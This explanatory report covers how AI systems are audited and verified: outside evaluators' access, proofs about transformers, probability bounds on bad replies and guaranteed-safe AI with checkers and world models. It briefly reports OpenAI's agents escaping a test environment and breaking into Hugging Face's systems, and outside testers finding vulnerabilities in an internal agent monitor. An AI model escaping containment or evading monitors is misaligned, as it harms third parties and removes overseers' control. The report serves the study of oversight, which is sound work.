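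How much the extra access helps probably depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. When the task was to measure whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the classifier's internals. Internal access was decisive for detecting a developer who answers a query with the response to a different input. When the task was to detect lies by four language models, access to one hidden layer provided most of the benefit, and access to further layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The classifiers in the first two tasks were very small, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to commercial systems.

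### Secrecy, security and access in late 2026

Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data, and that stolen weights could help criminals. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run white-box tests through an interface without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. They compare these arrangements to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites and to financial audits conducted under confidentiality rules. They concede that designing a secure interface is an open problem, since some innocent-looking measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. But a developer's own staff already pose a similar risk, especially when they leave for a competitor.

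In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on developers' discretion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, obtained somewhat more access that spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

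Access after an incident could be much narrower. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

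Under the deepest access arrangement so far, which Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR may publicly dispute those redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

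One employee each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR reported in October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities.

All this access is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The article questions Accenture's independence because the two companies already run a joint business group.

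Even METR's employee-level access does not include the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to NDTV. METR may not need the architecture to review incidents or safety practices. But the verifiers described in earlier sections need every weight and the exact order of operations, so an evaluator with this access could not use them to prove anything about the model.

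## Proofs about large language models from their weights

Nobody can currently use a language model's weights to prove that it is safe, even though the weights and the exact order of its operations describe it completely. Attention and normalisation are hard to bound tightly, and the errors in the bounds grow with the network's depth and the length of its replies. There is also no formula over tokens that defines a harmless reply.

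### Bounding attention and normalisation

Language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and update these vectors layer by layer. To update a token, an attention head computes a query from that token, and a key and a value from every token the head can use. Multiplying the query by each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

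If the input varies, the query and the keys both vary, so each score is a sum of products of two unknowns. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) bounds these products with planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then qk is at most q − k + 1 and also at most k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1, the first bound gives 3, and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. An earlier method always used the same plane. The new method uses the smaller of the two planes, a and b, written as a − max(0, a − b), so it can reuse the relaxations that other verifiers apply to ReLUs.

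Liu and colleagues tested this method on ten small transformers that classify the sentiment of a text, with 140 tasks for each. On most tasks it gave tighter bounds than the earlier method but took longer. Each proof covers every change that moves the vectors of chosen words by at most ε. It covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector is within ε of the original word's, and the proof may fail because of vectors that correspond to no word.

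A verifier can avoid this problem by working from a list of permitted substitutions. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the exact worst case over such a list is efficiently computable for a single head. Suppose the query is fixed and two words can each take two forms:

| Word | Form | Weight before normalisation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 1 | 0 |
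| 1 | Substitute | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Original | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Substitute | 3 | 2 |

To check whether the output can reach 1.7, the verifier computes weight × (value − 1.7) for every form and takes the larger result for each word. These results, −1.4 and 1.3, have a negative sum, so no combination reaches 1.7. The same test for 1.6 gives −1.2 + 1.4 = 0.2, so some combination exceeds 1.6. Further tests narrow the range containing the true maximum, 5/3. Twenty words with ten forms each have 10²⁰ combinations, but each test needs only 200 calculations. This method works only in the first layer, because after that each token's vector also depends on the forms chosen for other words.

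Finding an attention head's worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the inputs vary over continuous ranges. Ataei shows that this hardness comes from the product of query and key, not the softmax. The paper's method gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty. It analyses one head at a time, so it does not bound the whole model's output.

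Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides the result by its spread. For the vector (a, −a), with a between 0.1 and 1, the spread is a, so the normalised vector is always (1, −1), apart from a tiny correction. A verifier that bounds the numerator and the spread separately can conclude only that the first entry lies between 0.1 and 10.

The shape of the input set also affects the result. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about how an attention head behaves over a whole set of inputs, such as which token receives the most attention. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, a set built from paraphrases revealed a difference between two heads that a ball of radius 0.002 around the original vectors did not.

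### Depth and generated length

Each layer starts from the loose bounds of the layer before, so the looseness compounds. If every layer made the bounds 20 per cent wider than necessary, they would be 9 times as wide as necessary after the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, and about 2 million times as wide after the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The vision transformers that were hard to verify in the 2026 competition had about 70,000 parameters, a millionth as many as Llama-3.3-70B.

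A language model also runs once for every token it generates, and each token becomes part of the next input. If the bounds are too loose to determine which token comes next, the verifier has to follow every candidate. With two candidates at each step, a reply of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

### Specifying a harmless reply

Even with tighter bounds, a proof would still need a specification of the property being proved. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues acknowledge in *BEAVER* (2025) that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification. They instead use an oracle, a program that reads a finished reply and accepts or rejects it. Their privacy oracle rejects any reply that contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron archive, but a reply that gives an address with "at" and "dot" spelled out would pass. Their toxicity oracle is a neural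 network, so a proof about toxicity only establishes how that network would score the replies.

### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

BEAVER takes a fixed prompt and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the reply satisfies the oracle. Because the prompt is fixed, the verifier can run the network to get the exact probability of each next token, so it does not need to bound attention. It builds a tree of partial replies and always extends the most probable one.

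Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1.

1. BEAVER extends A. The reply ends there with probability 0.8, and the oracle accepts it. Accepted replies now have a total probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
2. It extends B. The reply ends there with probability 0.75, and the oracle rejects it. Rejected replies have a total probability of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.
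3. The remaining 0.29 is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0.56 and 0.85.

Computing these bounds took three runs of the network, including the one for the first token. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. Random sampling makes slower progress because drawing the same reply twice adds no information.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with an adversarial system prompt. They call a prompt risky if the bounds show that the probability of an unacceptable reply is above 10 per cent, safe if they show that it is at most 10 per cent, and open if they show neither.

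| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes on one GPU, or two GPUs for Llama. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling verifier, with 4.4 times fewer runs of the network. These are strong results for models of this size, but a prompt rated "safe" can still get a bad reply up to one time in ten.

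The replies were also at most 32 tokens long. If the most likely token has probability 0.9 at every step, the most likely 32-token reply has probability 0.034, which is high enough for a search to find the reply and check it. At 1,000 tokens, that probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Almost all the probability then lies in replies that no search will reach, so the bounds stay close to 0 and 1 unless the oracle can reject replies from their first few words.

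Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering. Wadhwa and colleagues sample this chain and bound only the answer that follows. Among chains whose draft code passed the security oracle, 22 per cent in one model and 49 per cent in another still led to a risky final answer, which someone reading only the chain would have missed.

Combining BEAVER with the Clopper–Pearson interval extends its guarantees from a single prompt to a distribution of prompts. This method shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. The guarantees apply to text sampled directly from the model's probabilities, and other sampling settings would need a new analysis. BEAVER uses those probabilities but does not examine the network's internals, so its proofs do not explain why a reply is likely.

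### What algorithms can decide

A natural test case for verification is whether any input makes a network produce a given output. The answer depends on how precisely the network calculates and how long its inputs can be.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers as memory. Bollig proves that the question is undecidable for ReLU recurrent networks that calculate with exact fractions. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move between states at random as they read a string. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string has a probability of at least ½ of leading to an accepting state. A recurrent network can store the probability of each state in its memory and update it exactly, so an algorithm that answered the question for these networks would also solve the automaton problem.

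The argument fails with fixed precision because the memory cannot hold arbitrarily long fractions. A memory of D numbers with k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, so the network is a finite automaton and the question is decidable.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) study simplified transformer designs. Many of these use hard attention, in which a head reads only the tokens with the highest score.

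| Arithmetic | Input length | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the input length | Unlimited | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits, one token read per head | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
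| Any computable arithmetic | At most n tokens | NP-complete, or NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary | Sälzer and colleagues |

NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory. The last row has two results because a bound of a million tokens takes only 20 binary digits to write, so the input can be exponentially longer than the question. In the EXPSPACE case, the shortest input that a network accepts can be doubly exponentially long in the network's size.

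Real language models use softmax, whose weights are never exactly zero. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a recent proof that the question is undecidable for two-layer softmax transformers with unlimited inputs, and notes that the one-layer case is open. It also shows that, with finite arithmetic and limited input length, proving that an output never occurs is already co-NP-complete for two layers with one head each. Exponentials cause difficulties even without long inputs, as Bollig shows for networks with activations such as tanh. Deciding every question about these networks in a general specification language is equivalent to a well-known open problem about arithmetic with exponentials.

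Transformers can compute more when they generate text. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation if their output length is unlimited. Rice's theorem then applies to them.

A deployed model has a limited context and fixed precision, so the undecidability results don't rule out verifying it. The hardness results are more relevant, but they concern only the worst case, like the one for ReLU networks. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes translating transformers into automata whose transitions carry numerical weights, so that verifiers can use existing automata theory. It also gives a statistical test of whether two such automata produce the same distribution of texts, within a tolerance.

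### Shorter proofs from understanding

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use knowledge of the algorithm to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

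The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64.

The networks use a simple method in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises the head's score for it by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. On the difficult input 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 still receives about 53 per cent of the attention.

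A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. If the largest number and the last number in the input are fixed, a mixture of other numbers is no more likely to cause a wrong answer than the most harmful of them would be if it filled all the free positions. The proof therefore checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers, and it assumes the worst about their order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

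Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by bounding parts of the calculation separately and adding the worst cases. The resulting bound can be very loose. For example, one part might contribute −5 or 5 depending on the largest number, while another contributes the opposite, give or take 0.1. The total is never below −0.1, but adding the separate minimums gives −10.1. Moving the second part's average for each largest number into the first part before taking minimums gives a bound of −0.1. This step is "averaging" in the table.

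| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic, with averaging | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Quadratic approximation of attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the proven accuracy bound by less than 5 percentage points. A more compact proof reduces the operations by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged. Among some proofs of equal length, the bound was tighter for networks that followed the simple method more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a wrong or vague explanation gives a weak bound.

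The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a single pattern accounts for almost all of the product. Approximating each matrix separately saves work, but the proof must then allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy falls to almost nothing. Similarly, if 10,000 unrelated errors are each 1 or −1, their total is usually around 100 in magnitude, but a proof with no information about their signs must allow for 10,000.

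In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and co-authors applied the method to networks that combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. This was a modest speed-up on another toy task, and nobody has produced a compact proof for a general-purpose language model.

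### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, studies estimates that don't require proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose assuming that quantities are unrelated until an argument shows a connection, and then correcting the estimate. One would then expect the leftover errors in a network to cancel, as random errors usually do.

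The two-neuron network from earlier sections shows how assuming independence can succeed or fail. Its neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each total is positive with probability ½, so assuming independence gives a probability of ¼ that both are positive, which is correct. Each total exceeds 1 with probability 1/8, so the same assumption gives a probability of 1/64 that both do. The true probability is 0, because the totals add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. A heuristic argument would include this fact as a correction. If both neurons instead received x₁ + x₂, the true probability would be 1/8, and the uncorrected estimate would be too low by a factor of eight.

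Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and chose tokens that the models rank first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4 billion samples, but allowed each method to run the network only 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling has about a 6 per cent chance of finding a one-in-a-million output.

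One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the rare token. The other fitted a distribution to the network's internal activations and extrapolated to the tail, in one case by assuming that two components of the activations were independent. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. This is disappointing for ARC's programme, because extrapolation is closer to a heuristic argument and importance sampling depends on finding the failures.

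Networks are also harder to understand than the small examples suggest. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and substantial work on a 432-parameter network had not produced a full explanation.

### Whether to accept an estimate

Supporters of heuristic arguments point out that worst-case bounds become useless when a network contains many small, unexplained errors, even if they are harmless in practice. A heuristic estimate can also cover failures that no one has triggered, so training a network to lower its estimated failure rate could reduce hidden failures, whereas adversarial training corrects only those that a search has found. This would be valuable against backdoors, whose triggers a search may never find.

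The main objection is that an estimate has no guaranteed bound on its error. If the argument omits a connection between two safeguards, the estimate may make a common failure look rare, and nothing in the result reveals the mistake. Someone who wants a low number could also present only the arguments that lower it. Training against the estimate makes the problem worse, because the network may learn to fail in ways the estimator misses.

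Estimates are also hard to check where they would be most useful. Wu and Hilton could compare theirs with the truth because they used a small network, and 4 billion samples were enough to measure probabilities near one in a billion. Sampling can't measure a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ in a large model, and accuracy at one in a million is weak evidence of accuracy at probabilities that small. An estimate can still help developers decide where to search for failures or which of two networks to prefer, but it can't serve as an upper bound on the failure rate in a safety case that needs one.

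## World models, checked outputs and the dispute over guaranteed safety

Because proofs about large networks are infeasible, some researchers propose leaving the network opaque and checking its outputs. The network submits each action with a proof that the action is safe. A small program checks the proof against a formal model of the environment and blocks the action if the proof fails. The proof can be no more reliable than that model, and researchers disagree about how reliable such models can be.

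### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known form of this proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its environment. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximate where feasible.
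- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable and how much risk is acceptable. Ideally, the public would deliberate on this.
- The verifier shows that the system, or a single output, satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation. The estimate is much weaker because it may still be too low when the computation stops.

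Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
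| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical formulas with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated black-box search for failures |
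| 5 | None; the property holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | Search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
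| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The scales do not measure difficulty, because how hard a level is to reach depends on the task. Checking simple arithmetic reaches level 5 on the first scale because arithmetic holds in every possible world. A claim about a bridge cannot reach that level in the same way, because it depends on facts about the physical world.

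### A dispatch plan from proposal to fallback

Suppose a town's grid operator asks an AI system how to supply electricity for the next hour. The world model forecasts demand of 95 to 105 megawatts (MW) and wind farm output of 20 to 35 MW. A gas plant can supply up to 70 MW, which is also the limit of its power line. A battery holds 30 megawatt-hours (MWh) and can deliver up to 25 MW. The forecast ranges are wrong in at most 0.1 per cent of hours, and the battery fails in at most 0.05 per cent.

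The specification allows supply to fall short of demand with a probability of at most 0.2 per cent, and requires that the line never carry more than 70 MW.

1. The AI proposes running the gas plant at 55 MW to save fuel. With demand at 105 MW and wind at 20 MW, this leaves a gap of 30 MW, which is more than the battery can deliver. The checker rejects the plan and returns this case as a counterexample.
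2. The AI proposes 60 MW and attaches a certificate. The gap lies between 95 − 35 − 60 = 0 and 105 − 20 − 60 = 25 MW, so the battery can always fill it, using at most 25 MWh over the hour.
3. The checker repeats the arithmetic and adds the two probabilities of failure. Their sum, 0.15 per cent, is below the limit even if the failures are related, so the checker releases the plan.
4. A monitor compares the measurements with the world model as the plan runs. After 20 minutes the wind drops to 18 MW. This is outside the forecast range, so the certificate no longer applies, and the monitor switches to a backup plan that runs the gas plant at 70 MW. Demand is 98 MW at that moment, so the battery covers a gap of 20 MW while the plant increases its output.

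The operator would have verified the backup in advance under weaker assumptions. With the gas plant at 70 MW, the battery can fill the gap as long as the wind farm produces at least 10 MW. The same backup takes over if the AI finds no acceptable plan in time. The backup burns more gas, so a failed check raises fuel costs rather than causing a blackout.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend both a monitor and a backup, because simply switching off a controller may be dangerous, as in a moving car. The backup must also be able to operate safely from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. If demand had been 105 MW when the wind dropped, the gap would have been 27 MW, and part of the town would have lost power before the gas plant could respond. A careful operator would therefore switch to the backup before the wind reaches the edge of the range.

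### Why checking can take less work than finding

The checker needed only a few additions and comparisons, but finding a good plan can take far more work. An operator who decides each hour whether to run each of 100 power stations has 2²⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules for one day, but checking one schedule against simple limits takes a few thousand calculations.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle. They note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code. People who could not follow the proof would then need to understand only the checker.

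Checking has less of an advantage over searching when a plan must work under every possible condition. In the example, the worst case is easy to identify because the gap grows with demand and shrinks with wind. In a large network of power lines, the certificate may have to divide the possible conditions into many cases and include a proof for each. There may be no short way to do this, just as a true statement about a ReLU network may have no short proof. Checking then still takes less work than searching, but it can't be finished before the plan is due.

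Checking an AI's outputs also avoids having to explain how it chose them. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and a world model may likewise be simpler than a policy that acts well in the world it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may not hold in every domain.

### What the operator still has to trust

In the worst case, the plan that the checker accepted leaves only 5 MWh in the battery, so the town may start the next hour with almost no reserve. The specification covered one hour and had no requirement for the reserve left afterwards. Requiring the battery to end the hour with at least 15 MWh would have ruled out the plan. The backup meets this requirement under the original forecast, because its largest gap is 15 MW.

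An optimiser makes such omissions more dangerous. A human planner might keep some charge in reserve out of habit, but a system that minimises cost will use that reserve if doing so lowers the cost and the specification allows it. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The world model may also be wrong. If it fails with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 per hour, this lower bound is 99.8 per cent for a day but about 42 per cent for a year. Proving a new plan every hour does not improve the yearly figure unless the operator also detects and corrects errors in the model.

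Bugs in the checker and faults in the hardware can also let an unsafe plan through. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. Even a correct checker could return the wrong answer on such memory. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest building systems from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with its own proof down to the physical level.

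### Whether proofs need a complete theory of the world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that advanced AI should run only on hardware that blocks any code without a proof of compliance, and that this is the only way to control it. They reasoned that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

Responding to both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and rules, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify its landing software. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed,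 and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete set of fundamental laws for everyday conditions. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience. Engineers also use tested models of beams, bearings and circuits, which they can translate into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean.

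Others in the same discussion answered that knowing the fundamental laws does not make predictions feasible. Nobody could work out how water freezes under pressure from those laws alone. Engineers use different approximations for different problems and often take the numbers from experiments.

Omohundro had a better argument, which is that a proof does not have to predict everything. For example, a weight on a spring with stiffness k and total energy E can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With E = 1 joule and k = 200 newtons per metre, that distance is 10 centimetres. Proving this limit requires no simulation or theory of atoms, and the limit still holds with friction, which only reduces the energy.

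The argument works because the mechanism is simple, and Omohundro's central proposal is to design systems that allow such arguments. Dickson's objection is therefore too general, because it includes machines that engineers build with a proof in mind. It remains strong for things nobody designed, such as the human body.

Omohundro also claimed that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any safety property that a system has. This overstates the theorem, which guarantees a proof only of statements that are true in every structure satisfying a given set of axioms. A real machine may be safe because of a fact missing from the axioms, and then no proof from those axioms exists. Even when a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

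### Measuring the starting conditions

A prediction also needs data about the current state of the world. Dickson argues that such data are unavailable for the threats that matter most. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 2 billion atoms in an unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

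These figures matter only if the proof depends on an exact simulation, but verifiers usually start from a range of possible states. If measurements put the spring's stiffness between 180 and 220, the weight stays within 10.6 centimetres, only slightly worse than before. The grid operator similarly did not need to know which households would switch on their ovens.

Ranges help only if the outcome does not depend too strongly on the exact values within them. No known coarse measurement of a new virus would show that it is harmless, because small differences in its genome, or differences between the people it infects, can determine whether it causes harm.

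### What a proof about DNA synthesis would cover

Dickson and his critics disagree most clearly about machines that manufacture DNA. The applications Dalrymple and colleagues list include an AI system that verifies whether a DNA sequence's risk of harm stays below a cautious limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating the sequence's effects on human bodies for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic shares his doubts, and says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

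Omohundro defended a narrower proposal in which a biosafety authority would sign each permitted sequence with a cryptographic key, and the machine would not make anything without a valid signature. The proof would then have to cover the machine's software, cryptography and protection against tampering, but not what a sequence does in a body.

The narrower version is much more plausible, but it relies on the authority to judge which sequences are dangerous. If the authority approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be correct. Another reader accused Dickson of attacking a stronger proposal than the one actually made. That criticism is fair for the signature scheme, but the application that Dalrymple and colleagues describe does require a model linking molecular structure to disease.

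### Matching the proof to the machine

Even a correct proof about a DNA machine applies only to a machine built as the proof assumes. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that every wire and transistor in the machine they receive matches the design. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the hardware at all. He concludes that relying on such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

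Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering, along with signed records of how each component was made and maintained. This would let a remote user confirm which program a machine is running. The user would still have to trust the manufacturer and the tamper sensors, so some inspection would still be needed, though less than before.

Omohundro pointed out that millions of bridges stand for decades because engineers follow tested design rules, and he proposed having AI systems prove that their designs follow the same rules. A critic replied that the rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules may not withstand powerful adversaries and said that they would have to become stricter. A proof of compliance is therefore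 more useful against a careless or mistaken designer than against a hostile one who is more inventive than the people who wrote the rules.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs but not much with modelling or specification until it was too late. The first half has held up well, since AI theorem provers have improved quickly. The second half is harder to judge. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs for experts to audit, but a readable program may still predict badly.

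### Software, machines and people

The case for proofs is strongest for software, because its environment can consist of code that the verifier reads exactly. In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA put formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, on real vehicles such as a helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. But software that resists attack may still harm others. A proof can establish that a program never overwrites its own memory, but proving that its ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server would require an exact model of every server it might contact.

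Proofs about engineered physical systems hold under stated conditions. When researchers verified ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems to which ACAS Xu belongs, they assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults. Such assumptions are useful if someone can measure how often they fail and a monitor can detect the failure in time. Omohundro conceded in the discussion that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and that the aim is to bound their probability and limit the damage. This position is more defensible than the absolute language of the 2023 paper.

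Human behaviour is the hardest to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This works for the demand forecast because thousands of individual choices add up to a fairly predictable total. It fails when one person's reaction decides the outcome. For example, a true statement from a chatbot can mislead if somebody repeats it out of context, and a model that allows every possible reader and use would rule out almost every answer.

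Dalrymple and colleagues also defend world models more generally. They argue that an AI system would need an accurate understanding of the world to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible. But a verifier has to cover every plan the system might submit, while an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker's understanding may also lie in weights that nobody can read. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing these down in a formal model at least exposes them to criticism, although they may still be false.

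### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system, among those with published budgets, is a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme is backed by £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple led it at first.

In 2024 ARIA planned to use an advanced AI system to help build a "gatekeeper", which would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). The Next Web (2024) reported that the agency wanted a scalable demonstration in one domain, possibly electricity grids or supply chains, by the end of the programme. ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications, and set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the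 machine learning. It also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to the speed of progress in general-purpose AI, which made a specialised system for using the tools seem less worthwhile. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, one of his co-authors on the 2024 framework, took over as director.

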